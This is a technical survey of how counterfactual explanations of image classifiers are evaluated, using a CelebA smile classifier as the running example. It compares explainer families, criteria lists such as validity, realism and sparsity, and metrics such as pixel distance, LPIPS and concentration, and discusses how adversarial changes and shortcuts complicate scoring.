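# Evaluating counterfactual explanations of image classifiers: are the changes interpretable and representative of the target class?

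## What a query-based explainer does

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and its learning is stored in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. A query-based explainer is one way to find the reasons behind a single decision. It takes an image and a class other than the one the classifier chose, and synthesises a changed version of the image that the classifier assigns to that other class. The difference between the two images serves as the explanation.

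In the glossary for its own explainer, Funke Lab calls the image to be explained the query image. That image's original class is the source class, the class to change it to is the target class, and the changed image is the counterfactual image.

Researchers in this field often use smiling faces as an example. They train a classifier on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as "smiling", "bald" and "young". If the query image shows a woman with a closed, level mouth, the classifier might output "not smiling". With "smiling" as the target class, a good explainer returns an image of the same woman in the same light, with the corners of her mouth raised and her cheeks slightly fuller. Comparing the two images shows that the shape of the mouth and cheeks affects this classifier's decision.

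The word "counterfactual" comes from philosophy, where it describes statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions such as lending. Their explanations state which input values produced a score and which other values, with all else constant, would have produced a different one. They add that such a statement describes only what the decision-maker believes, which may not match reality. For faces, this means that a counterfactual image shows "smiling" as the classifier has learned it, which may differ from what people mean by a smile.

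A heatmap, the more familiar kind of explanation, colours each region of the image by how much it contributed to the score. For the smiling classifier, the colour would probably gather around the mouth, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier responded to the raised corners, the visible teeth or the lipstick. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *LeapFactual* that such maps show where the class-related features are but not what pattern is there. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) add in *Looking in the Mirror* that one common type of map tends to highlight similar regions for similar classes.

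Heatmaps are least useful when people can't see the evidence. *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026) explains detectors of manipulated photographs, which often rely on artefacts too fine for people to see, so a heatmap that points to them gives an analyst nothing to inspect. Its explainer uses a heatmap only to decide where edits may go, and the counterfactual image then shows what has to change there. A counterfactual image can also show changes that aren't confined to one area, such as a shift in colour or image quality.

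### The search problem

Most explainers solve some version of the following problem, which Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, and Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write in nearly the same form:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y_{\text{target}} \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

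Here x is the query image, written as a list of numbers. A colour image 96 pixels square takes 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 numbers. The candidate x' is a list of the same length. The function d measures how far apart the two images are, either pixel by pixel or by comparing the features a network computes from them. The classifier is f, and y_target is the target class, here "smiling".

The last symbol, M, stands for the data manifold, the thin region that photographs of faces occupy within the space of all possible pixel settings. Filling in the 27,648 numbers at random would produce coloured static, practically never a face. One can move through the manifold in far fewer directions than there are pixels. For example, the head can turn, the light can dim or the mouth can open. Requiring x' to lie on M means requiring that it could pass for a real photograph.

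Each part excludes a different useless answer. Without the distance, any photograph of any smiling person would qualify, and the comparison would mix up the smile with differences in nose, haircut and background. Without the condition on f, the best answer is the query image itself, at distance zero. Thiagarajan and colleagues show the effect of dropping the manifold with a query image that has missing pixels. Without a manifold term, their search returned an image that the classifier assigned to the target class but that still had pixels missing. With the term, the search filled them in.

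Wachter and colleagues' original formula had no manifold condition. It minimised d(x, x') plus λ times the squared gap between the classifier's output and the desired output, raising λ in steps until the output came close enough. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, observe that any image that is close to the original and changes the prediction meets the definition of an adversarial example. They therefore also require the counterfactual image to be reasonably probable among images of the target class, which is stricter than requiring it to lie on M. A realistic face with a level mouth lies on the manifold of faces, but it is improbable as a picture of someone smiling. In training, however, they sort their example images by the classifier's predictions, so their method again learns the classifier's version of the target class.

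Even solving the full problem does not guarantee a good explanation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows two counterfactual images for the change from "not smiling" to "smiling". The person smiles in the first, while in the second the mouth is unchanged and a watermark on the photograph becomes more opaque. The second image can still satisfy every condition in the formula, because a photograph with a watermark is realistic. It suggests that the classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the class in the training data without defining it. Delzer and Bender call this a false counterfactual explanation, though it is arguably more useful than the first to someone auditing the classifier.

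The distance term can also favor less informative changes. Bender and colleagues describe a face already on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that tips the decision may faintly alter a combination of unrelated pixels, but a person would learn more from one decisive change to the mouth.

### Adversarial changes

An adversarial change flips the prediction but is too small or too noise-like for a person to interpret. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such changes in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that the same perturbation can mislead a second network trained on different data, which matters when someone uses one network to check images made to change another's prediction.

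Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output. The simplest classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of input numbers, w the list of weights and η the change to the image, the score moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. Suppose every input number shifts by the same small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift raises the score, and the total increase is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The increase grows with n, even though no input number changes by more than ε. With n = 27,648 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 194 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues used that value of ε to change how GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time,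 classified a photograph. It corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

An adversarial change can accurately reflect what a classifier responds to without explaining its decisions. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the original images, and 99% after a change of ε = 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The added pattern was the sign of each weight, so it was faithful to the classifier, but a person would hardly connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

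Such changes are not rare. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks, the standard design for images. They prove that when the weights are random, and under some assumptions about the network's shape, one step along the gradient flips the decision with probability at least 0.95. The length of the step is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector and d (here a number, not the distance function) is the number of entries in that vector. For the 96-pixel face, √d is about 166. The theorem does not cover trained face classifiers, but it suggests that the weakness comes from the architecture.

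Training a classifier on adversarial examples can make it less vulnerable to them. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, one network's error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became more localised and easier to interpret. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) accordingly limits its remark about imperceptible noise to attacks on undefended models. But an explainer has to work with the classifier as it is, since retraining would produce a different classifier.

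Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name" and attributed the problem to images that lie slightly outside the space of real ones. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that both solve the same optimisation problem but proposes two differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, judged by the true label, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. By the first criterion, the darkened watermark would count as adversarial because the person still does not smile, even though anyone can see and name the change. An evaluation therefore has to check separately for misclassification and for changes that people cannot interpret.

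The manifold condition removes much, but not all, of the noise. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output also has small, erratic variations among realistic images, and a search for the nearest image that flips the prediction can exploit those too.

### Families of explainers

Nobody can write the data manifold down as a formula. Explainers differ mainly in what they put in its place.

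The simplest methods search directly over the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the target score, and the method takes many small steps in that direction while penalising distance from the original image. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that, on non-smiling faces, these methods tend to make minimal, irrelevant changes. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions some newer methods that force the change to be sparse so that it stays local.

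A second family of methods searches the latent space of a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Because the search changes this list instead of the pixels, every candidate looks more or less like a face. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) take this approach in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, and liken their method to an adversarial attack on the image's representation. Cao and colleagues object that the search typically stops just past the classifier's learned boundary, so a handwritten 8 turned into a "6" may lack key features of a real 6.

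Inversion works backwards from chosen internal features of the classifier to an image that would produce them. DISC, an inversion method by Thiagarajan and colleagues, needs neither the training images nor a ready-made generative model. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the boundary between two classes as a mirror in the classifier's feature space. They move the query image's features towards their reflection and train a network to generate the image at each point along the way.

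Most recent work uses diffusion or flow models. A diffusion model makes images by removing noise in many small steps, and a flow model follows a learned velocity field from noise, or from one set of images, to another set of images. The usual method is to add some noise to the query image, then turn it back into a clean image while using the classifier's gradient to push it towards the target class. But the classifier learned from clean images, so it gives poor guidance on noisy ones. Zeng and colleagues, in *FiRe*, keep the noise at one level and predict a clean image from the noisy one in a single step. Ntrougkas and colleagues use a flow whose nearly straight paths make this kind of one-step estimate sharp enough for the classifier to guide the change.

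Other designs restrict what the gradient can do. *MaskDiME* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) confines the edit with masks computed from the classifier's gradients. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient into a part that works with the flow and a part that opposes it, and weakens only the opposing part. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) steers the edit with named concepts that a user can switch on or off. Sevellec and colleagues learn a flow that takes an image directly from the source class to the target class, without first turning it into noise.

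Generative models make counterfactual images realistic, but a model trained on thousands of smiles can produce a convincing one regardless of what the classifier responds to. Chowdhury and colleagues object that images made this way do not explicitly reflect the classifier's decision boundaries.

The flip rate, the share of counterfactual images that change the prediction as intended, also does little to help choose between explainers. In *CLEAR*, Zeng and colleagues compare seven explainers with reported flip rates on the smiling task, and all seven succeed on between 95% and 99.6% of images. Their scores on FID, which compares the statistics of synthesised and real images and is better when lower, range from 2.18 to 18.1. The explainer with the worst FID, an early diffusion method named DiME, scores best of the seven on another measure, which checks whether a face's other attributes change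 together as they naturally would.

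## Deciding what a good explanation must show

Since flip rates are so similar, an evaluator needs some other reason to prefer one explainer. Thiagarajan and colleagues want the synthesised changes to be interpretable and representative of the target class, with "smiling" as their example. A change is interpretable if a person can notice and name it, and representative if it adds features typical of the target class.

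A change can be interpretable without being representative of the target class, or the reverse. Suppose the explainer puts sunglasses on the woman with the level mouth, and the classifier then outputs "smiling". Anyone can see and name the sunglasses, but they are not typical of people who smile. If the explainer instead swaps in a photograph of a different woman laughing, the new image shows a typical smile, but too much else has changed for anyone to tell which difference changed the output. Raising the corners of the original woman's mouth by a fraction of a pixel makes her face more like a smiling one, but no one would notice.

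Whether a change is interpretable also depends on the viewer. Thiagarajan and colleagues applied their explainer to photographs of skin lesions and found that its changes matched the signs clinicians use to recognise melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. A dermatologist could probably name those changes, but a patient might see only a darker blotch.

### Two meanings of "representative"

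A feature can be typical of the target class in the world or of the class as the classifier has learned it. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) deliberately created a case where the two differ. They selected CelebA photographs so that every smiling face had blond hair or bangs and every other face had dark hair and no bangs, then trained a smile classifier on them. Their explainer, also called DISSECT, produced one series of images in which the hair turns blond and another in which bangs appear. These changes are representative of "smiling" as this classifier learned it, but not of smiling in the world.

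Thiagarajan and colleagues do not say which meaning they intend. They use real, labelled photographs to judge the counterfactual images, which suggests they mean the class as it exists in the world, or at least as the people who labelled the photographs understood it.

### The lists of criteria

Evaluators can choose from several published lists of criteria, which overlap but use different names. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) uses four criteria from earlier work. A counterfactual image is valid if it changes the classifier's prediction, proximal if it looks similar to the query image, and sparse if it changes few attributes, for example by adding only sunglasses rather than sunglasses, a hat and a beard. Rotating the photograph by ninety degrees is sparse, since only one thing changes, but not proximal.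 The fourth criterion, diversity, applies to a set of explanations. A diverse set might add sunglasses in one image, a beard in another and a scarf in a third, rather than only trying different brands of sunglasses.

Even validity has more than one definition. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) first define it as any change of prediction, but their experiments count only changes to the target class. The definitions agree when there are only two classes, but with ten handwritten digits, a 7 that was meant to become a 3 and is now classified as a 9 is valid only under the first definition. They tested five explainers on every possible target class and found that results for one target can be misleading about the others. They also distinguish minimality, which requires that no other valid image be closer to the query image, from similarity, which only requires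 the distance to the query image to stay below a threshold.

DISSECT produces series of images in which one concept, such as blond hair, gradually becomes stronger. Ghandeharioun and colleagues judge these series on five criteria:

- Importance means that the classifier's output follows the series. If the explainer aims for a target-class probability of 0.7, the classifier should output about 0.7.
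- Realism means that the images could pass for real ones. The measures are FID and the accuracy of a separate classifier trained to tell real images from synthesised ones.
- Distinctness means that different series change different things. Another network looks at the query image and the changed image and tries to identify which series the change belongs to.
- Substitutability is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on synthesised ones.
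- Stability means that adding a little noise to the query image barely alters the explanation.

In 1993 Swartout and Moore proposed that explanations from expert systems, programs built on knowledge that people had entered, should provide fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency. Bender and colleagues adapt the first three to images. Fidelity requires the change to be plausible in practice and the classifier to respond to it strongly. Understandability requires that only a few features change, counted in terms a person would use, such as hair or mouth, rather than pixels. Sufficiency requires enough information to act on, which for them means several different counterfactual images for each query image.

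The table shows roughly how the three lists correspond.

| What the evaluator checks | Rodríguez and colleagues | Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Bender and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output moves as intended | valid | importance | fidelity |
| The image could be real | – | realism | fidelity |
| The image stays close to the query image | proximal | – | – |
| Few features change | sparse | – | understandability |
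| Several explanations differ from one another | diverse | distinctness | sufficiency |
| A classifier can learn the class from the images | – | substitutability | – |
| Similar query images get similar explanations | – | stability | – |

Papers can use the same score to measure different properties. Rodríguez and colleagues report FID as a measure of proximity, while Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it for realism. FID compares two collections of images, so it can't measure whether one face still resembles its query image. The word "fidelity" has no settled meaning either. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, finds that many of them use it interchangeably with "faithfulness" and "truthfulness". Some also expect a faithful explanation to capture everything the model relies on, which one counterfactual image could hardly do.

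Measures that share a name can also rank explainers differently. Kareem and colleagues used several measures of plausibility, meaning how realistic an image is given the original data. On handwritten digits, the explainer with the best average on one measure had the worst average on two others.

Only substitutability directly tests whether the images contain what is typical of the target class in the real world. An explainer could do well on every other criterion in the table by turning hair blond.

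### The hair or the mouth

Fidelity and representativeness conflict when a classifier has learned a shortcut. If a smile classifier relies on hair colour, a faithful explanation changes the hair and can leave the mouth as it was. An explainer that raises the corners of the mouth shows a smile but misrepresents how this classifier makes its decision.

Rodríguez and colleagues prefer the counterfactual that changes the hair. They call a counterfactual image trivial if it adds or removes the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. Their example is a smiling face that the classifier labels "not smiling". Widening the smile may correct the prediction, but it doesn't explain the mistake. If changing the skin colour corrects the prediction, the developer has found a racial bias.

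Their explainer, DiVE, searches for non-trivial changes. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, turns each face into a list z of 128 numbers. DiVE then estimates how much each number affects the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_z \ln p(y \mid z)\,\left(\nabla_z \ln p(y \mid z)\right)^{\top}\right]$$

p(y | z) is the probability the classifier gives to class y for the face rebuilt from z, and the average is over images and classes. A large value on the diagonal means a small change to the corresponding number in z strongly affects the classifier's output. Such numbers probably encode the classified attribute itself, so one version of DiVE holds them fixed and searches for explanations that change the others. Another version uses the whole matrix to group numbers that act together, and limits each explanation to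 changes within one group.

Rodríguez and colleagues score explainers with a second network, which they call an oracle. It is built on a face-recognition model that was trained on a different task from the classifier's and on about ten times as much data. An explanation succeeds if the classifier and the oracle give the counterfactual image different labels. If the classifier switches to "smiling" while the oracle still outputs "not smiling", something other than the smile presumably changed the classifier's prediction. They separately measure how close the counterfactual image stays to the query image in the oracle's features.

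The main CelebA benchmark uses 320 photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. Rodríguez and colleagues plot those results as curves, but they give exact figures for a classifier of the attribute "young". An earlier explainer, Progressive Exaggeration, produced non-trivial explanations 5.1% of the time, and another, xGEM+, 18.6%. Giving xGEM+ the same kind of autoencoder as DiVE raised its score to 34.6%. Basic DiVE reached 43.5%, the version that holds influential numbers fixed 43.0%, and the version that groups them 51.1%. On this attribute, the autoencoder made a large difference, but holding the influential numbers fixed made no real difference. Progressive Exaggeration had by far the lowest score but would have ranked first on sparsity, because it changed the fewest attributes per image, 3.7 on average against 4.6 for the best version of DiVE.

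The second benchmark uses Synbols, a program that draws characters in many fonts. Rodríguez and colleagues generated 100,000 small black-and-white images of 48 characters in more than 1,000 fonts. They gave each of 16 characters its own group of similar fonts, so that a classifier could learn to recognise the character by its font. The letter h, for example, came in heavy fonts such as Alfa Slab One, and â in narrow ones such as PT Sans Narrow. An explanation succeeds if the classifier's prediction changes to a new letter while the oracle's stays the same. The results are again plotted as curves, with the DiVE versions that use Fisher information ahead of the others and xGEM+ behind. The order was the same when DiVE's autoencoder was trained only on the other 32 characters.

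xGEM+ and DiVE scored much closer together when people judged the images. Twenty participants looked at counterfactual images that had changed the classifier's prediction, and said whether the classified attribute was present. They disagreed with the classifier on 38.4% of xGEM+'s images and 41.9% of those from the best version of DiVE. This gap of 3.5 percentage points is far smaller than the 32-point gap for "young", though the two aren't directly comparable because these images covered many attributes. The participants' answers also correlated only weakly with the oracle's (0.17 to 0.37), perhaps partly because the oracle had been unsure about half the original photographs.

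The success rule has other weaknesses. An adversarial change that flips the classifier's label but not the oracle's counts as a success, although it reveals no shortcut a person could name. DiVE's autoencoder makes such changes less likely, but the rule would not catch them. Taken literally, the rule would also count some corrected mistakes as failures. Rodríguez and colleagues open with a classifier confused by sunglasses, and suggest showing the same face without them, which the classifier then recognises correctly. The classifier and the oracle would agree on that image, so it would not count as a success.

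The score also depends on the classifier. If a smile classifier responded only to the mouth, an accurate explainer would find no non-trivial changes and so would score near zero. Success rates are therefore comparable only between explainers applied to the same classifier.

### Four possible outcomes

The possible results for a single image differ in whether the classifier's prediction flips and whether a person sees the target class in the image. In the table, the query image is a face with a level mouth and the target class is "smiling".

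| | A person sees a smile | A person sees no smile |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction flips** | Debugging: the classifier probably responds to the mouth. Learning about the class: a usable picture of smiling. | Debugging: a shortcut, or a weakness to adversarial changes. Learning about the class: misleading. |
| **The prediction does not flip** | Debugging: the classifier may be missing real smiles. Learning about the class: a usable picture of smiling, but no account of the decision. | Debugging: weak evidence that the classifier ignores whatever changed. Learning about the class: nothing. |

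Most users would be reassured, perhaps too easily, if the prediction flipped and they saw a smile. Rodríguez and colleagues mention that lipstick may go with smiling in CelebA. If an explainer adds both a smile and lipstick, the lipstick alone may have flipped the prediction, and someone who notices the smile may not look further. Checking this would require an image with only one of the two changes, which is a good practical reason to ask for sparsity.

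When a counterfactual image flips a smile classifier's prediction without showing a visible smile, the developer needs to know whether people can interpret the change. If the hair has turned blond, the training data may need more photographs of dark-haired people smiling, whereas faint noise suggests making the classifier more robust. Many scores do not distinguish these cases. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found that on more complex datasets some measures rate tiny adversarial-like changes above better counterfactual images. They recommend combining measures so that each aspect of quality is covered by at least one.

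Evaluations tend to leave out counterfactual images that fail to flip the classifier's prediction. Bender and colleagues calculate their fidelity, sparsity and diversity scores only on images that flipped it, and Rodríguez and colleagues showed their participants only such images. But images that fail to flip the prediction can also reveal what a classifier relies on. If it uses hair color to detect smiles, a dark-haired woman with a clear smile who is still labeled "not smiling" reveals this about as well as a blond woman with a level mouth who is labeled "smiling".

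The explainer can also be the reason a prediction doesn't flip. Kareem and colleagues attribute many failures to time limits, restricted searches or faulty implementations. One of their explainers, PIECE, found a counterfactual image for only 27% of the source and target pairs they tried on handwritten digits, compared with 75% on small photographs of objects and animals.

### What each side gets right

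The best argument for showing shortcuts is that a developer can act on them. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not. When DiVE changed faces to "smiling" for this classifier, the oracle labelled 89% of the results male, compared with 42% for a classifier trained without the bias. An explainer that could change only mouths would have missed the bias. Bender and colleagues argue that an image that clearly reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not, even if its quality is poor. Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues also value changes that alter the classifier's response in unexpected ways, and they criticise existing measures for not reflecting how useful explanations are to people (*Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, 2023).

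But a surprising change may not be the most important one. If a classifier relies mainly on the mouth and slightly on hair colour, DiVE can hold the mouth fixed and show the hair. Under Bender and colleagues' idea of fidelity, changing the mouth would be better because the classifier responds to it more strongly. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly treats leaving out secondary factors as a loss of completeness, not of fidelity, provided that what remains is true of the model. It also requires that any factor presented as decisive was decisive. By that standard, an image that changes only the mouth would be faithful though incomplete. An image that changes only the hair would mislead anyone who took hair colour for the main basis of the classification, so users should know that the explainer holds the mouth fixed by design. Calling a changed mouth "trivial"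 is also harsh if the developer doesn't yet know whether the classifier responds to mouths.

A counterfactual explanation that helps a developer can mislead someone who wants to learn about the class. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe a melanoma classifier that relies partly on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A counterfactual image with ink beside a harmless mole is a valuable warning to the developer, but a medical student who took it as a picture of melanoma would learn something false. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* treats changes to such features, which correlate with the label but do not cause it, as a fault in the explainer. That is reasonable if the image is meant to teach someone about melanoma, but if it is meant to explain the classifier, removing the ink hides part of what the classifier relies on.

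Producing several counterfactual images for each query image eases the conflict. In the melanoma example, one image could show a jagged border and another the ink, and a dermatologist could say which is a sign of the disease. An evaluator would still have to decide whether the image with the ink counts for or against the explainer.

Evaluators have to decide what a good explanation must show before they measure anything. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* makes the general point that an explanation has to be faithful to some reference. The reference can be the model's own decision logic, or evidence and expert knowledge about the subject. For a smile classifier, the evaluator can choose between these by deciding how to score one test case, a counterfactual image in which the hair turns blond, the mouth stays level and the prediction flips to "smiling". The image should score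 well if the purpose is to find out what the classifier has learned and it does rely on hair colour, but badly if the purpose is to show what smiling looks like.

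## Measuring whether a person could see and read the change

Before people can judge whether changing someone's hair to blond is a good explanation, they have to notice that the hair has changed. Evaluators can rarely ask people to look at thousands of image pairs, so they compute scores meant to indicate whether a person could notice and name the change.

### Pixel distance

The simplest scores subtract the query image from the counterfactual image. If δ is the list of differences and n its length, the usual ways to turn it into one number are

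$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\delta_i^2$$

All three are zero for identical images. They differ in how they treat a few large changes compared with many small ones. One value that changes by 0.5 adds as much to the first sum as fifty values that each change by 0.01, but it adds fifty times as much to the mean squared error (MSE).

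The elastic net distance combines two of these. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) defines it as β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², where β weights the first term, and uses it to measure sparsity, with lower values better. Hvilshøj and colleagues use the same name for ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂, without the weight or the square. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, this second version becomes 255 times larger, while the squared term in the first becomes 65,025 times larger. Elastic net scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if both the formula and the pixel scale match.

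Adversarial changes score very well on measures that reward small changes. Van Looveren and Klaise compared six versions of their search on handwritten digits, with 1,500 counterfactual images for each. The version that used only the prediction and the elastic net distance got the best elastic net score, but when it started from a 2, its result still looked like a 2. Versions that also pulled the image towards typical examples of the target class changed it more and produced a clear 0. They describe this as a trade-off between sparsity and interpretability, but by "interpretable" they mean close to the training images of the target class, which is also what their "interpretability metrics", IM1 and IM2, measure.

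Hvilshøj and colleagues found the same problem when they compared explainers. On handwritten digits, counterfactuals from a plain gradient search had an average elastic net distance of 16, compared with 99 for those from an explainer based on a generative model. In one example, where the query image was a 7 and the target class was 9, the counterfactual that still looked like a 7 scored about ten times better than the one that looked like a 9.

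The ranking reversed on FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset in which ten pixels in the top-left corner, rather than the digit, determine the label. The generative explainer had the smallest distance, 6.8 against 11.6 for the gradient search, because it changed the corner and left the digit alone. A small distance is a good sign when the right change is known to be small, but nobody knows in advance how many pixels should change to add a smile to a face.

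### Perceptual distance

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a pretrained network's responses to corresponding patches of the two images. Despite its name, it is a distance, so identical images score 0 and more similar images score lower. A related score, S³, is the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors that another network computes for the two whole images. More similar images score higher, up to 1.

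Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend replacing pixel distances with LPIPS because it corresponds better to what people see. Their results give this some support. They applied one explainer to seven classifiers, using 300 photographs of animals, food and landscapes. For one classifier, SimCLR, the explainer often produced incoherent images. These images had the second-lowest pixel distance of the seven sets but the second-highest LPIPS, so only LPIPS reflected this problem.

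But a low LPIPS does not rule out an adversarial change. Counterfactual images for a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes had the highest average LPIPS, 0.38, and other networks classified 66% to 76% of them as the target class. Images for four of the other classifiers had a lower average LPIPS, 0.29 to 0.32, but other networks classified only 28% to 64% of them as the target class. Väth and colleagues conclude that smaller perceptual changes may be enough to fool a classifier without really changing the class.

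An untrained network with random weights had the lowest LPIPS, 0.26. None of its counterfactual images reached the target class, but the explainer still altered them slightly because it also uses guidance from a second, robust classifier. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding images that fail to flip the prediction, which would remove this case but keep adversarial changes that do flip it.

### Concentration

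Distances do not show where an image has changed, so Thiagarajan and colleagues also measure concentration. They take the absolute difference at each pixel, ignore differences below 0.05, and draw a box around the remaining pixels. Concentration is the share of the image that this box covers, from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Suppose an explainer adds a smile to a photograph 96 pixels square, and all the differences above the threshold fit in a box spanning columns 25 to 72 and rows 53 to 88, counting from the top left. The box is 48 pixels wide and 36 high, so it covers 1,728 of the 9,216 pixels, and concentration is about 0.19. If one stray pixel in the top-left corner also exceeds the threshold, the box grows to 72 by 88 pixels, or 6,336, and concentration rises to 0.69, even though a person would still see the same smile.

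The concentration score can also be too favorable. If every pixel changes by 0.007, as in the adversarial example from Goodfellow and colleagues, no difference passes the threshold, so there is nothing to draw a box around. Concentration is then 0, the best possible score, even though nobody can see the change. This is a good reason to report concentration together with pixel error, as Thiagarajan and colleagues do.

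They tested five versions of their inversion method. All five compare images through the classifier's internal features, but they differ in how they keep the image natural. The baseline uses a simple penalty that favours smooth patches and limits pixel values. Two others generate the image with an untrained convolutional network (a "deep image prior") or with a network that maps each pixel's coordinates to a colour (an "implicit representation"). The last two add error prediction, a manifold term based on a network that estimates the classifier's likely error on an image. For the face results, they changed 5,000 CelebA photographs from "not smiling" to "smiling", and for the lesion results, they changed 800 melanomas from ISIC 2018 to ordinary moles.

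| Version | Faces: pixel error | Faces: concentration | Lesions: pixel error | Lesions: concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty (baseline) | 0.36 ± 0.18 | 0.43 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.17 | 0.36 ± 0.16 |
| Deep image prior | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.16 | 0.14 ± 0.08 | 0.32 ± 0.14 |
| Implicit representation | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.13 |
| Deep image prior + error prediction | 0.19 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.15 | 0.23 ± 0.14 | 0.25 ± 0.09 |
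| Implicit representation + error prediction | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.18 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 |

Thiagarajan and colleagues say that a larger error with consistently lower concentration is ideal, because the change is then visible and local. But the baseline has the largest error on both datasets, and they call its images uninterpretable, with irrelevant changes all over. They also criticize the second and third versions, whose errors are so small that the changes are hard to see. The error of their preferred version, the last, falls in between. So a higher pixel error is not always better or worse, even within this one table. Van Looveren and Klaise, who want a low error, would have ranked the deep image prior first.

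The versions' concentration scores fall in the expected order, but the gaps are sometimes small. On lesions, the baseline scores 0.36 and the deep image prior 0.32, a small difference compared with the spread of either version's scores.

The pixel errors are also hard to interpret as absolute numbers. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, squared differences could not exceed 1 inside the box and would be below 0.0025 outside it. The mean squared error could then hardly exceed the concentration, yet on faces the last version has an error of 0.22 and a concentration of 0.18. Thiagarajan and colleagues must have used a different pixel scale or a different way of averaging, so their errors can be compared with one another but not with figures from elsewhere.

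A low concentration also isn't always desirable. Turning hair blond or making a face look older affects a large part of the photograph, but a person can easily name either change.

### Sparsity over named attributes

Another approach counts how many attributes that people would name, such as "smiling", "lipstick" or "blond hair", differ between the two images. A separate network labels the attributes in each image. The average count over all image pairs is called the mean number of attributes changed. Lower is better, so an explainer that returned the query image unchanged would get the best possible score, 0. Bender and colleagues credit this measure to DiVE, the explainer that avoids trivial changes.

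Bender and colleagues use the size of each change instead of counting labels. For faces, a network outputs 40 numbers, one for each CelebA attribute. If Δ is the list of differences between the network's outputs for the two images, then

$$\text{sparsity} = 1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

where the average leaves out the largest difference. The score is 1 if only one attribute changes and 0 if all change equally, so higher is better. Suppose there were only four attributes, and "smiling" changed by 4, "high cheekbones" by 1, "lipstick" by 0.4 and "young" by 0.2. The average of the last three is 0.53, and sparsity is 1 − 0.53/4, or about 0.87.

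The score would still be 0.87 if all four changes were a thousand times smaller, because the formula measures whether one attribute dominates, not whether a person could see the change. It also penalizes the explainer for changing the cheekbones, although they normally rise when someone smiles. Van Looveren and Klaise make a similar point about measurements of cell nuclei, where the average radius should typically grow if the largest radius does. Their sparsest counterfactuals tended to change one without the other.

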